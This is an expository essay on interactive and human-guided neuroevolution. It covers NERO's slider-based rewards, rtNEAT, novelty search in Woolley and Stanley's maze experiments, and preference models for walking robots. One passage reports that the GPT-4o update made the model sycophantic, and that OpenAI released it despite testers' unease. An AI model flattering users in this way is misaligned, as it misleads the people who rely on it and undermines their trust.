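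Bryant and Miikkulainen (2007), in *Acquiring Visibly Intelligent Behavior with Example-Guided Neuroevolution*, tried to produce such behaviour in Legion II, a strategy game in which Roman legions defend cities and farms against barbarians. A person played twelve games under each of two written doctrines. One required a legion guarding a city to stay there, and the other let it move one cell away. Both also barred a guard from ending its turn with a barbarian at least as close to the city as the guard was. The program evolved networks to control the legions and, in each generation, adjusted them towards the person's moves.

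Although the aim was subjective, the doctrines were explicit, so Bryant and Miikkulainen could count how often the evolved legions broke them. In all six comparisons, legions evolved with the examples followed the doctrines sooner and more closely than legions evolved without the examples. The fitness function still rewarded good game scores, and Bryant and Miikkulainen note that this can pull a population away from the style of play it is supposed to learn.

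Nobody in this experiment chose parents by eye. A trainer who chose the legions that looked most disciplined would need the same sort of count to check whether they actually followed the doctrine.

### Hunches and written functions

Woolley and Stanley see the trainer's influence as the method's strength. They argue that automated searches involve people too, because researchers write the fitness functions. To write one, a researcher has to guess in advance the order in which behaviours should appear. A trainer makes such guesses during the search, while looking at the candidates, and can act on hunches too subtle to put into a formula. A few minutes of choosing candidates may therefore use a researcher's knowledge better than hours of designing a function.

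OpenAI's backflip experiment supports them. Its researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and the resulting backflip was much less elegant than the one trained on human judgements, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The handwritten function was

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 height + 0.1 vel_act + 0.05 backslide)

where backroll is the speed of backward rotation, vel_act measures how hard the joints drive the movement, and backslide is the speed of backward travel.

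The case for written functions is that other people can inspect them. Anyone who reads this one can see that a robot gets no reward unless it rotates, that height counts for more than backslide, and that no term rewards a clean landing. A colleague can object to the 0.3 or add the missing term. The 900 judgements behind the better backflip can't be inspected this way, and the person who made them may not know what they were responding to. Bryant and Miikkulainen thought it likely that their player had subconsciously used the overhead view of the map, which the legions did not have, even though the player had tried to ignore it.

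Inspecting a formula shows what earns a reward, but not how a population will evolve in response. Distance to the goal is a clear measure, yet in a maze it can lead a population into a dead end. A trainer's hunches can also be partly inspected, since a program can record every screen shown and every choice made. Bryant and Miikkulainen mention inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour the rewards that would explain it, as a way to study a person's unspoken motives. But this estimate comes after the choices, and it can include only the features that someone thought to measure.

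The GPT-4o update gives each side some support. Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company went ahead because the measured results and users' reactions were good, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had noticed something the metrics missed. But the users' approval was also a set of unexplained preferences, and it supported the wrong decision. OpenAI responded by adding a specific test for sycophancy and promising to give hands-on impressions more weight.

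Woolley and Stanley's argument is strongest as a claim about search, and gives much weaker support to the idea that trainers know what they have selected for. A researcher's values shape a fitness function just as a trainer's values shape a population, but other people can read the fitness function and dispute it.

### Is "objective" the right word?

An objective function gives the same candidate the same score whenever it appears, so a trainer whose criteria drift is not strictly applying one. For example, if a trainer picks the fastest robot for 15 generations and the slowest for the next 15, a single criterion fitted to all 30 choices could show no preference for fast or slow robots, even though the trainer chose by speed every time.

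Researchers have met this problem when training programs to imitate people. Bryant and Miikkulainen describe two projects in which programs learned to fly a simulated aeroplane from recordings of human pilots. In both, an expert first had to divide the recordings into segments because the pilots' goals changed during the flight. It is unclear whether the task required this or the learning methods were too weak to manage without it.

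A trainer's criteria can stay stable. In *Genetic algorithms reveal profound individual differences in emotion recognition* (Binetti, Roubtsova and colleagues, 2022), people bred faces to match a given emotion, and the variety among the faces they selected stopped changing within seven rounds. "Objective" is a fair term for the criteria of someone working towards a fixed target like this, but it suits open-ended exploration less well. Woolley and Stanley describe their users as having no explicit objective, and someone who follows whatever looks interesting may have no stable implicit one either.

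One way to test whether a trainer had a single objective is to fit a criterion to the first half of the trainer's choices and see how well it predicts the second half. If it predicts poorly and the trainer was not careless, the trainer is better described as having had a series of objectives, each applied to the population produced by selection under the previous one.

### Testing the claim

To test directly whether trainers' values shape the outcome, researchers could give different trainers the same starting population, task and instructions, then measure how far their final populations diverge. Each trainer would repeat the session several times with new random mutations, because chance would lead even trainers with identical criteria to different robots. If trainers' values do shape the outcome, the final populations should differ more between trainers than between one trainer's sessions.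 The differences should also appear in the traits on which the trainers' selection differentials differed.

Measuring only how far the trainers' populations diverge would miss any bias the trainers share. If they all liked smooth trails, their populations could be similar and still have drifted from the task. The experiment therefore also needs automatic runs that select for performance on the task itself. Runs with random selection are needed too, to show how much chance contributes.

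Binetti and colleagues studied a close parallel, in which people evolved faces rather than agents. The 336 participants bred faces for the same four emotions, seeing ten faces at a time over ten generations. They were generally satisfied, with average ratings between 5.4 and 5.8 out of 7, but the faces they produced differed considerably. Nearly a third of the sad faces fell into the statistical cluster made up mainly of fearful ones.

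To estimate the effect of chance, Binetti and colleagues simulated choosers who all aimed at the same face. About 94 per cent of the differences between participants' faces were larger than the average difference in the simulation. This is good evidence of real variation, but weaker than it may seem, because roughly half of all pairs would exceed the average by chance alone. The participants also began from random faces rather than one shared set. Carlisi and colleagues' earlier study used repeated sessions, and each person's results stayed consistent over time there too.

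*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with language models, using fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, instead of evolution. The researchers collected ratings of the same pool of responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different social groups. Men rated the responses as less toxic than women did, and models trained on men's ratings produced more toxic text. Models trained on ratings from liberal or White participants scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservative or Black participants.

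These differences were small, between 0.035 and 0.049 on the study's scales, but they held across seven different models. People within each group also disagreed considerably, so a group is only a rough substitute for an individual trainer. Another language model did the scoring, and although its scores agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, how it judged emotional awareness may have favoured some groups' models over others.

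The researchers' own decisions about how to collect and combine the ratings had larger effects on toxicity than the raters' gender.

| Comparison | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's ratings | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale or yes/no scale | 0.044 |
| Keeping every rating or taking a majority vote | 0.084 |
| Keeping every rating or only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

In each row, the first option gave the less toxic model. The gap in the last row may partly reflect the amount of data, because raters disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of responses and a unanimity rule discards them all. The other comparisons suggest that whoever designs the rating form can influence the result at least as much as the people who fill it in.

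## What do players get when they set the rewards themselves?

NERO, short for NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives, is a video game in which players train teams of simulated robots to fight teams trained by other players. The player sets the rewards, and the program scores the robots and breeds from the better ones. The player doesn't pick parents or steer robots in battle. The objective is therefore a written function that other people can inspect, but the player who sets it watches the population and can change it at any moment.

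Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin began the NERO project in October 2003, and more than 30 student volunteers built the game over about two years. Stanley, Bryant and colleagues (2006) report in *Real-Time Evolution of Neural Networks in the NERO Video Game* that the game had over 50,000 downloads and that players with no earlier exposure to machine learning were training robots to do complicated tasks.

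### Evolution without generations

NEAT, the method that evolves the robots' networks, normally replaces the whole population at once. In a game this would look odd, because every robot would change its behaviour at the same moment and then stay the same until the next generation. In *Real-Time Neuroevolution in the NERO Video Game*, Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen (2005) therefore introduced real-time NEAT (rtNEAT), which replaces one network at a time.

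Training starts with 50 robots on the field, each with a simple random network. Radar sensors register how close enemies are in each direction, and rangefinders measure the distance to walls and other objects. Others detect whether an enemy is in the robot's line of fire and where the nearest enemy's bullets are heading. The network's outputs set the direction of movement and whether to fire. Every robot starts from the same area, the factory, and returns there when its time runs out, so no network scores well just because it started in a good spot. The program averages each network's results over several trips, and older trips gradually count for less.

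Every 20 ticks of the game clock, the program carries out one replacement:

1. It divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species, as in ordinary NEAT.
2. Among the networks that have played for more than 500 ticks, it removes the one with the lowest adjusted fitness.
3. It picks a species at random, favouring those with a higher average fitness, and crosses two of its members to make a child.
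4. It puts the child's network into the robot that has lost its own.

After every five replacements, it also re-sorts the population into species, aiming for about four. Fifty replacements, the equivalent of one full generation, take 1,000 ticks.

The minimum age gives each new network time to show what it can do, but it also limits how fast evolution can run. Stanley and colleagues express the trade-off as

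I = m/(nP)

where I is the share of the population too young to remove, m is the minimum age, n is the number of ticks between replacements and P is the population size. In NERO this comes to 500/(20 × 50), or one half. The program creates 25 networks in 500 ticks, and those 25 are always too new to judge. Faster replacement would leave too few proven networks to breed from, while slower replacement would bore the player.

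### From sliders to fitness

The player sets the rewards with a panel of sliders, one for each kind of behaviour, such as approaching enemies, hitting a target, getting hit, following teammates or spreading out. A slider can reward the behaviour or punish it. The program measures how much of each behaviour a robot shows and converts the result into a standard score, z, which is the number of standard deviations above or below the population's average. Fitness is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by its slider's weight:

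F = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

The conversion puts distances and bullet hits on the same scale. Animal breeders use a similar weighted sum, called a selection index, to improve several traits at once.

Suppose a player sets a weight of +1 for approaching the enemy and −1 for being hit, and the field contains a bold robot and a cautious one.

| Robot | Approaching (z) | Being hit (z) | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
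| Bold | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5 |
| Cautious | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 |

The program will tend to remove the bold robot and breed from the cautious one, so caution spreads. This may surprise a player who gave the two goals equal weight because they wanted an aggressive team that takes reasonable care. With these scores, the bold robot scores higher overall only if the weight for approaching rises above about 2.15. The player can't easily work out that figure in advance, so they find it by moving the slider and watching the field.

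Caution may also be temporary. A robot that gets close (z = 1.2) and takes few hits (z = −0.6) scores 1.8 and beats both the others, so it will take over if mutation and crossover ever produce it. Something similar happened when players rewarded robots for approaching a gun turret without getting hit. The robots evolved to run round the side, away from the bullets, and attack the turret from behind.

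Because standard scores rate each robot against the others, the average fitness stays close to zero however good the team becomes, so the player has to judge progress by watching. The penalty for a hit also changes, even if the player doesn't move the slider. If the number of hits has a standard deviation of 4, one extra hit lowers a robot's score by a quarter of a point. Once most robots dodge well and the standard deviation falls to 0.5, the same hit lowers it by two points. Selection may therefore shift from large differences between robots to very small ones.

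### What players asked for and what they got

The simplest exercise rewarded robots for approaching a single stationary enemy. At first they scattered around the factory in all directions. After an average of 99.7 seconds over ten runs, 90 per cent of them were approaching the enemy successfully. Stanley and colleagues judged success partly by eye, but the change was easy to see. Some robots swung left and others right, probably because robots on identical paths kept colliding and slowing one another down.

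A player can also reverse the reward. *Interactive Neuroevolution* describes what happens when the player abruptly moves the slider for approaching enemies from reward to punishment. Even in a team that attacks well, a few robots stand still, wander about or run away. Under the new weight, these former failures have the highest fitness, and within a few reproductions their offspring take over. The reversal works quickly because the population already contained the behaviour the player now wants.

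To train robots to avoid enemies, players drove an enemy robot at them with a joystick. The robots learned to run away backwards, with their guns still pointing at the enemy. Stanley and colleagues explain that this let the robots shoot as they fled. Shooting would help a robot reproduce only if hits on the enemy were also rewarded. If they weren't, a simpler explanation would be that robots from a population already trained to face the enemy could escape most easily by backing away. In either case, the players asked for distance from the enemy, and evolution produced the backwards retreat.

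More elaborate behaviour needed a series of exercises. Players trained robots to reach an enemy behind one wall, then added more walls until the robots could cross a whole maze. The robots followed whatever wall stood between them and the enemy until they came to an opening, without planning a route, and this also got them through a second, quite different maze. *Interactive Neuroevolution* adds that the method works only if the maze has no deceptive traps, where heading towards the target leads a robot into a dead end. In another exercise, robots had learned to reach a flag through the shorter of two hallways when a player began attacking them there. Two minutes later they were using the other hallway, where a wall protected them from the player's fire.

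The developers scripted the robots' aiming instead of leaving it to evolution. Players could reward hits, but aiming evolved slowly, and the developers found it unpleasant to watch robots fire in all directions while they learned. The script points the gun at the enemy closest to the direction the robot is facing, up to 30 metres away, and the network controls when to fire. All the teams therefore aim well without any player having selected for it. The developers' taste in what looks good on screen affected every player's robots, much as the choice of adjustable facial features limited the faces that people could breed in Carlisi and colleagues' study.

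### What won the first battles

For a battle, each player assembles a team of 20 robots from as many training sessions as they like. The robots then act on their own. Five hits destroy a robot, and the battle ends when one side has none left. If the survivors avoid each other, the side with more robots wins. Unlike the training score, the result depends on an opponent that the player did not set up.

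Several of NERO's programmers held the first tournament in 2004. A team of seekers, trained to chase and attack, met a team of avoiders, trained to run away backwards while shooting. The seekers won six of ten battles, lost three and tied one. The avoiders did well when they reached a corner in time to gather and ambush the seekers. Stanley and colleagues call the two tactics fairly evenly balanced, and the results support this. If each of the nine decisive battles had been a coin toss, the seekers would still have won at least six about a quarter of the time.

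The winning team in the tournament succeeded because its trainer had noticed in earlier battles that chases often ended at the walls around the field, where robots trained to attack from behind could not get behind their enemies. The trainer therefore set up an exercise against a turret with its back to the wall. The robots learned to hover nearby, fire when the turret turned away and back off quickly when it turned towards them. This works when several teammates are close, since an enemy can face only one of them at a time. The wall-fighters beat the seekers in all ten battles, a result that would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance if the teams were evenly matched.

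The simplest successful seeker network had no hidden nodes, while the wall-fighters always needed at least two. A trainer who had only moved the sliders would probably not have got the wall-fighting tactic, because "approach the turret without getting hit" describes both attacking from behind and hovering at the wall. Which one worked depended on the turret's position, which the trainer chose after seeing what went wrong in real battles.

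These results come from a few teams that the game's programmers trained for an empty, walled field. Ten battles between the same two teams show only that one was better than the other, not that fighting at walls beats seeking in general or that an ordinary player could have trained such a team.

### A tournament of 156 teams

A much larger test came in 2011, when Peter Norvig and Sebastian Thrun taught an online course on artificial intelligence. Students could train a NERO team as an optional assignment, and the organisers ran a tournament in which the teams played one another. *Interactive Neuroevolution* reports 156 entries, though Miikkulainen's February 2026 lecture slides of the same title give 159. The best team won 137 times and the next 130, followed by two teams with 126 wins and others with 125, 124 and 123.

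The teams did differ in skill. If each team met every other once, a team with an even chance in each match would have won about 78 of its 155 matches, and would almost never have won 137 by luck. The order just below the top is less certain, because teams separated by three or four wins could easily have changed places in a second tournament.

The researchers sorted the teams by what their robots did in various situations and found ten main strategies. None was clearly more successful than the others, and the most important factor was how well a team carried out its strategy. If one strategy had dominated, training for victory would have pushed players towards it. With ten strategies doing about equally well, a player who liked ambushes could breed for them without losing many more matches. The variety among the teams may therefore partly reflect the students' tastes, but differences in skill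 and chance mutations would also produce variety, and counting wins can't show how much each contributed.

The best teams also beat each other in a cycle, with team A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. *Interactive Neuroevolution* concludes that a single best strategy is unlikely to exist, because different opponents call for different behaviour. One cycle is weak evidence for this, since three evenly matched teams would form one by chance a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger if the same cycles reappear when the teams play again. The conclusion is also plausible because the wall-fighters beat the seekers by exploiting their habit of running straight into an enemy's fire at the wall, which other teams may not share.

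If strength depends on the opponent, no slider setting is best in general. A player who tunes the rewards until the team beats one rival may make it weaker against another. Players of the original game could reduce this risk by mixing robots from different training sessions. NERO 2.0 took this further by having players train specialists, such as defenders, chargers and snipers, and decide during the battle where to send each one.

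Players enjoyed the surprising behaviour that evolved. In some teams, robots worked in groups of three that approached together, fired at the same enemy and retreated together, a formation well established in military training. According to Miikkulainen's slides, engineers and designers at game companies loved the approach, but managers did not, because they already had a formula that sold and found the lack of control over the outcome "scary".

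### Scripts, advice, examples and shaping

Sliders are an indirect way to tell a robot something obvious, such as how to walk round a wall. *Human-Assisted Neuroevolution Through Shaping, Advice and Examples* (Karpov, Valsalam and Miikkulainen, 2011) compared scripts, advice, examples and shaping on the wall, moving-target and waypoint tasks. Its 16 participants worked in OpenNERO, an open-source version of the game, where the waypoint task was to collect four targets. The reward was fixed, with one point for each target reached and up to a tenth of a point for smaller progress. The study therefore tested how well people can help robots reach a goal that somebody else has set.

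The participants were first-year university students with some experience of neuroevolution in a game. The researchers randomly assigned each student one kind of help to use alongside scripting. The students had 150 minutes for six combinations of task and method, so they could not spend the full 30 minutes on each. Afterwards they rated the methods.

| Method | Place in participants' ratings | Attempts (wall, moving target, four targets) | Task on which it was fastest |
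|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1st | 5, 6, 6 | Wall |
| Scripting | 2nd | 14, 16, 14 | None |
| Shaping | 3rd | 6, 6, 6 | Four targets |
| Advice | 4th | 4, 3, 2 | Moving target |

Participants rated advice lowest, even though it was the fastest way to catch the moving target. Scripting, which they rated second, produced no solution to that task. Only the top rating, for examples, matches a clear success. Karpov and colleagues think the ratings largely reflect how easy or enjoyable each method was, and they note that steering a robot by hand was the most fun. Scripting may also have appealed because it gives its author complete control, even when the rules are wrong. But the evidence for a mismatch between ratings and results comes from few people, since only about four had used advice.

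The same problem affects the speed results. Advice did best on the moving-target task, but based on at most three attempts. Karpov and colleagues also left out each participant's first trial, because people improved noticeably once they got used to the interface. They measured speed by dividing the total time all participants spent on a task, including failed attempts, by the number of solutions. With so few attempts, one failure can change that figure a lot.

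The explanations for the results are more convincing than the numbers. Shaping worked with the four targets, which a participant could add one at a time, but it failed with the moving target. A slow target requires different behaviour from a fast one, so training on the slow one did not prepare robots for the fast one. Advice did better with the moving target, partly because evolution could correct mistakes in the details of a participant's rule, whereas a script contains the same kind of rule but has nothing to correct it.

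Karpov and colleagues also ran evolution 30 times on each task without human help. It did well on all three, though the best form of help was faster each time. On the wall task, evolution alone did better than advice, shaping and scripting, and only examples beat it. The unassisted runs also had a computing advantage, because they ran in the background, four to five times faster than when the game displays every robot. Participants spent part of their time writing rules, steering robots or thinking, so successful help needed far fewer trials in the simulated world. That would matter most with physical robots, where each trial is slow and expensive.

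### How far NERO reveals its trainers' influence

NERO is interactive evolution only in Takagi's broader sense, because a formula determines which robots survive. A player may admire a robot's graceful turn, but this doesn't help the robot survive unless a slider rewards whatever makes the turn graceful. NERO therefore gives strong evidence that people can redirect a population by stating what they want, but much weaker evidence that their unstated tastes become the objective.

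Players supply little information whether they pick parents or set rewards, but the program uses it differently. Picking one robot out of 12 gives at most 3.6 bits, and the trainer has to look again before the next choice. Six sliders with 20 positions each would supply at most 26 bits, but that setting governs every replacement until the player changes it, because the game measures distances and hits itself. This probably helps explain why a team can learn to approach an enemy in 100 seconds, while a trainer who picks parents by eye may need many screens.

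Players' tastes can still influence evolution in ways other than the reward settings. A player decides when a team looks good enough to save, which saved team to load for further training and which robots to take into battle. Loading one team and abandoning another is selection by eye, applied to whole populations. Karpov and colleagues mention that players could also punish unwanted behaviour directly by lowering a robot's fitness, which comes close to choosing survivors.

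Players also adjust the sliders according to their impressions. A player who raises the reward for approaching whenever the team looks timid is using a formula, but changing it in response to what they see. The final slider positions would then reflect only the last stage of training, while the robots also carry the effects of every earlier setting and exercise. To reconstruct what the player had selected for, an observer would need a record of all the settings, when they changed and what was on the field at the time.

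A direct comparison could separate the two kinds of influence. Two groups of players would start with the same robots and task, but one group would set sliders while the other picked parents by eye. If the second group's robots consistently gained features that the first group had no slider for, such as smooth turns, that would be good evidence that players have tastes they never put into words.

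## Does human choice find behaviour that automatic search misses?

NERO's robots could cross a maze only if it had no dead ends in the direction of the target. A person watching the screen can see when robots are stuck in a dead end. To measure how much this helps, Woolley and Stanley compared three kinds of automatic search with people who bred maze robots. Other researchers have tried related methods on walking robots.

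### How a fitness function can mislead

A fitness function is deceptive when it rewards steps that lead away from the solution. Suppose a robot's fitness is its closeness to the goal when its time runs out. One robot drives into a dead end and stops 20 units from the goal, with a wall in between. Another takes the correct exit from the first chamber, which leads away from the goal, and stops 90 units from it. The program keeps the first robot and discards the second, although only the second was on a route to the goal.

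The robot in the dead end has reached a local optimum, where every small change to its network lowers its score. To get out, it would have to turn round and drive away from the goal, but any descendant that starts to do so scores lower than its siblings and is discarded. The discarded robot was a stepping stone, an intermediate candidate that leads to a solution, often without resembling it.

This also happens outside mazes. *Rapid Human-Computer Interactive Conceptual Design of Mobile and Manipulative Robot Systems* (Hornby and Bongard, 2015) describes a robot that was meant to swing along under a row of hanging rungs. Some evolved robots instead climbed up between the rungs and walked across the top. If a walker gets slightly further than a swinger that falls off early, a fitness function that measures distance gives the walker a higher score.

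Deception may also explain why more complex abilities are hard to evolve. Lehman and Miikkulainen, in *Overcoming Deception in Evolution of Cognitive Behaviors*, argue that learning, communication and memory often require a network to accumulate structure that brings no immediate benefit. A robot with half the connections it needs to remember a turn scores no better than a robot with none of them, so evolution often settles on behaviour that needs no memory.

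### Searching for novelty

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search in 2008 as a way round this problem. It ignores the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The program first reduces each robot's behaviour to a few numbers. In the maze, these are the coordinates of the place where the robot stopped. It then calculates the sparseness of that behaviour, which is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

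ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new behaviour and μ₁ to μₖ are the most similar behaviours found so far. With k = 3, a robot that stops 2, 3 and 4 units from its nearest neighbours scores 3. A robot that stops 30, 40 and 50 units from its nearest neighbours scores 40 and is much more likely to reproduce. Woolley and Stanley used k = 15. The program also keeps a permanent archive of behaviours whose novelty exceeded a threshold, so that robots can't score well by returning to places the population has already explored.

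Under this rule, a robot that stops in a dead end scores well only until a few robots have stopped there. After that, selection favours robots that end up somewhere else. Searching for new behaviours is less wasteful than trying every possible network, because a great many networks produce the same behaviour. NEAT also helps by starting with simple networks, so the search exhausts the simple behaviours before trying those that need more structure.

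Using final position as the measure makes the task easier. The hard maze covers about 39,000 square units and the goal circle about 79, so if the robots' stopping points were spread evenly over the floor, about one in 500 would succeed by chance. Other tasks have far larger spaces of possible behaviour, and Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that novelty search can explore these without finding a solution. They hoped that a person could guide the search while the program did most of the exploring.

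### The maze experiment

Woolley and Stanley had six other people do the choosing, all of them familiar with evolutionary algorithms and novelty search. Each person bred five solutions to a medium maze and five to a hard one, for a total of 30 runs per maze. Woolley and Stanley also ran each automatic search 30 times on each maze, with a population of 250.

Besides *Step*, which breeds one ordinary generation from the robots marked on the panel of 12, the users had two automatic operations:

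- *Novelty* created 250 variants of the marked robots and ran novelty search on them until it had found at least 12 sufficiently new behaviours. The program judged newness against everything it had come across in the session.
- *Optimize* also began with 250 variants, but selected for closeness to the goal until a robot succeeded or the user stopped it.

The table gives the average number of robots that each method had to test before one reached the goal, with standard deviations in brackets.

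| Search | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Human-guided | 6,729 (8,068) | 7,481 (6,610) |
| Novelty search | 22,116 (10,157) | 33,320 (20,949) |
| Fitness along the correct path | 22,594 (11,982) | 26,954 (18,464) |
| Fitness by closeness to the goal | 55,066 (47,339) | Solved in only 4 of 30 runs |

Human guidance was also faster in elapsed time, even though the program had to wait for the user. Users took an average of 402 seconds on the hard maze, while novelty search took 3.5 times as long and the correct-path search 2.5 times as long.

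On the hard maze, plain fitness search nearly always missed behaviour that people found. The other two automatic searches also found it, but they needed about four times as many trials as people did. On this task, the advantage of human choice over a good automatic method was speed.

Users made an average of 32 choices per run on the hard maze: about 19 *Novelty*, nine *Step* and four *Optimize*. If they looked only at the first page of each new panel, they saw about 400 robots. The program tested most of the 7,481 robots without showing them to users, and the starting pools of 250 account for roughly 5,700 of these tests. Users contributed mainly by deciding where each short automatic search should begin.

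Runs varied widely. On the medium maze, the standard deviation for human-guided search exceeded the average, which means most runs were short and a few were very long. The number of choices on that maze varied just as much, with an average of 30.1 and a standard deviation of 40.5. The 30 human runs also came from only six people, who gained practice as they went, so the runs were not independent.

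Even so, the difference on the hard maze is not easily explained by chance. In the worst case, each person's five runs would be so alike that they counted as one, leaving six independent results. The gap between human-guided and correct-path search would still be more than four times its standard error, the typical error in a difference between two averages. It is less clear whether other people would do as well. Users who already understood novelty search knew when to ask for it, and Woolley and Stanley (2014) report in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration* that these users tended to use *Novelty* early in a run and *Optimize* at the end. A beginner might press *Optimize* too soon and lead the search into a dead end.

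Users could also restart a run, which the automatic searches could not do. The abandoned trials still counted towards users' totals, but restarting can save many trials when a few bad runs take far longer than the rest. Plain fitness search might have solved the hard maze more often if it had restarted whenever its best score stopped improving, which a program can detect without human help.

### Smaller networks

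People also bred simpler networks. Their solutions to the hard maze averaged 0.5 hidden nodes, compared with 3.3 for novelty search and 3.5 for the correct-path search. On the medium maze, the averages were 0.23 for people and about 3 for each automatic method. An average of 0.5 means that at least half of the solutions had no hidden nodes, so robots can solve the hard maze with their sensors wired directly to their steering and speed.

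Woolley and Stanley take the smaller networks as further evidence that the users made good decisions at important moments. But much of the difference in size may come from people reaching a solution in fewer generations. Each child has a 5 per cent chance of gaining a node, whether or not the robot needs it, so a line of descent gains about one node every 20 generations. At that rate, 0.5 nodes take about ten generations and 3.3 nodes take about 66.

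### Could the users simply see the way out?

The users looked down on the whole maze, which no robot could do. They knew which openings led to the goal, and an automatic search that measured closeness in a straight line did not. Woolley and Stanley expected this objection and designed the correct-path search to answer it. They placed a series of waypoints along the route and set the fitness to

f = n + (1 − d)

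where n is the number of waypoints the robot has reached and d is its remaining distance to the next one, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A robot that has passed three waypoints and covered 40 per cent of the way to the fourth scores 3 + 0.4 = 3.4. Dead ends no longer earn a high score, so the main source of deception is gone.

This search did about as well as novelty search and much worse than the users. Building the route into the search, at least with this formula, was therefore not enough to match them. Woolley and Stanley explain that the correct path through the maze differs from the one through the space of possible networks. A robot may get further along the route than any other and still be a poor parent, because no small change to its network would get it round the next corner. Users could also see signs of trouble that the waypoints did not measure, such as needless loops.

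But besides seeing the maze, the users could call up a panel of novel robots at any time, an option the correct-path search didn't include. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the users' advantage came from their judgement or from combining several kinds of search.

The 2014 paper adds a test that better distinguishes between these explanations. Five people bred robots for the same mazes, with six runs each per maze. They could see the whole maze and use *Step* and *Optimize*, but they had no *Novelty* button.

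| | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Robots tested, with *Novelty* | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Robots tested, without *Novelty* | 12,741 | 24,447 |
| User operations, with *Novelty* | 30 | 32 |
| User operations, without *Novelty* | 149 | 1,180 |

Without *Novelty*, people still needed far fewer trials than automatic novelty search on the medium maze. On the hard maze, they averaged 24,447 trials with a standard deviation of 26,691, so their result is indistinguishable from the automatic results of 26,954 and 33,320. Seeing the route gave them no clear advantage there, and the maze took so many operations that most people could not finish a run in one sitting.

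In the typical runs that Woolley and Stanley plotted, plain fitness search concentrated endpoints in the dead ends, while novelty search spread them fairly evenly. Users left the dead ends nearly empty and produced clusters at the junctions, with or without the *Novelty* button, so this pattern seems to come from the choosing itself. Users without the button also steered the search sensibly, but they had less to choose from. Woolley and Stanley think that a panel of novel robots, whether good or bad, helps people by showing where evolution could go next.

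Robots can learn people's preferences from how they rank trajectories, gestures or voices. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that existing techniques select which options to show mainly to learn these preferences quickly and accurately, and neglect what users expect from the process.

The 2014 test has a flaw, because the *Step* button mutated connection weights with a strength setting of 0.1 for users with *Novelty* and 0.8 for those without. Stronger mutation makes children less like their parents, so a user who picked a robot that had almost turned the corner might have got 12 children that drove quite differently. Some of the extra operations could be due to the stronger mutation and not to the missing *Novelty* button. The medium-maze difference between the two groups is also only about 2.2 times its standard error, which is much weaker evidence than the very small p-value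 the paper reports for its medium-maze comparisons.

These users appear to have restarted often. Their solutions to the hard maze averaged 1.2 hidden nodes, whereas more than 1,100 consecutive *Step* operations would have added over 50.

A more decisive test would give a program all three operations and let it pick robots from the same panels, either at random or by their waypoint scores. If people still needed far fewer trials than the program, the difference would have to come from something they saw in the trails. Without this comparison, the experiments are much stronger evidence for combining a person with novelty search than for human judgement alone.

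### Preferences between walking robots

Progress is unusually easy to see in a maze drawn from above. González de Prado Salas and Risi (2017), in *Interactive Evolution of Complex Behaviours Through Skill Encapsulation*, observe that complex or multi-skill behaviour is still hard to produce with ordinary interactive evolution. Most work on physical movement therefore keeps a fitness function and adds human preferences to it.

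Hornby and Bongard summarise an experiment they published in 2013. A four-legged robot had to walk round a wall to reach an object on the far side. The fitness function compared the robot's light sensor readings with those it would get at the target, so a robot could score about 0.88 out of 1 by walking up to the wall and staying there. From time to time, the program showed the user two robots, and the user chose the better one. The program trained a small network, the user model, to predict these choices and used its predictions alongside the fitness function. Combining the two produced a solution in less time than using either alone.

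Hornby and Bongard then tested whether two users would be better than one. In this version, the program multiplied each robot's fitness by its predicted appeal to the users, a number between 0 and 1. For example, if a robot pressed against the wall scored 0.88 for fitness and 0.3 for appeal, and one heading for the wall's right-hand edge scored 0.80 and 0.9, their products would be 0.26 and 0.72. The second robot would rank higher despite its lower fitness.

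Simple programs stood in for the people. Each one compared a pair of robots every 60 seconds during a 30-minute run, and always chose the one further to the right, or further to the left, halfway through its walk. Both choices were sensible because a robot could get round the wall on either side.

| Simulated users | Runs in which a robot got past the wall |
|---|---|
| One, preferring the right | 53 of 300 |
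| Two, both preferring the right | 86 of 300 |
| Two, one preferring each side | 25 of 300 |

Adding a second user who agreed with the first raised the success rate from 18 to 29 per cent. Adding one who disagreed cut it to 8 per cent, even though either user's advice would have worked if followed consistently. Part of the drop occurred because the program had to train three user models instead of one (one for each user and one for both together), which left time for only about 2,500 generations per run instead of 3,100. But adding a user who agreed slowed the program nearly as much and still raised the success rate, so most of the drop must have come from the disagreement.

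The program was supposed to use the joint model only when the two users agreed, but when they disagreed it still used that model in 53 per cent of generations. The two users never judged the same robot, so the joint model could fit both sets of answers without contradiction. When the program used separate models, it favoured any robot that at least one user would like. Hornby and Bongard suspect that this split a population of only 30 into two groups and slowed both.

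These figures show how the algorithm responds to preferences, but not how well people choose. The simulated users were never careless, and they followed a rule that the experimenters knew would help. The experiment also had no runs without users, so it can't show whether conflicting advice is worse than none.

### Showing instead of choosing

A trainer who selects from a panel has to wait until something promising appears. If every robot on the screen walks into the wall, the trainer cannot convey the idea of going round it by choosing among them, but could demonstrate it. *Avoiding Local Optima with User Demonstrations* (Celis, Hornby and Bongard, 2013) describes a system that let users demonstrate what they wanted in a task that combined walking with avoiding an obstacle. Giving a demonstration is more tiring than picking a favourite, so the system stored and reused each one.

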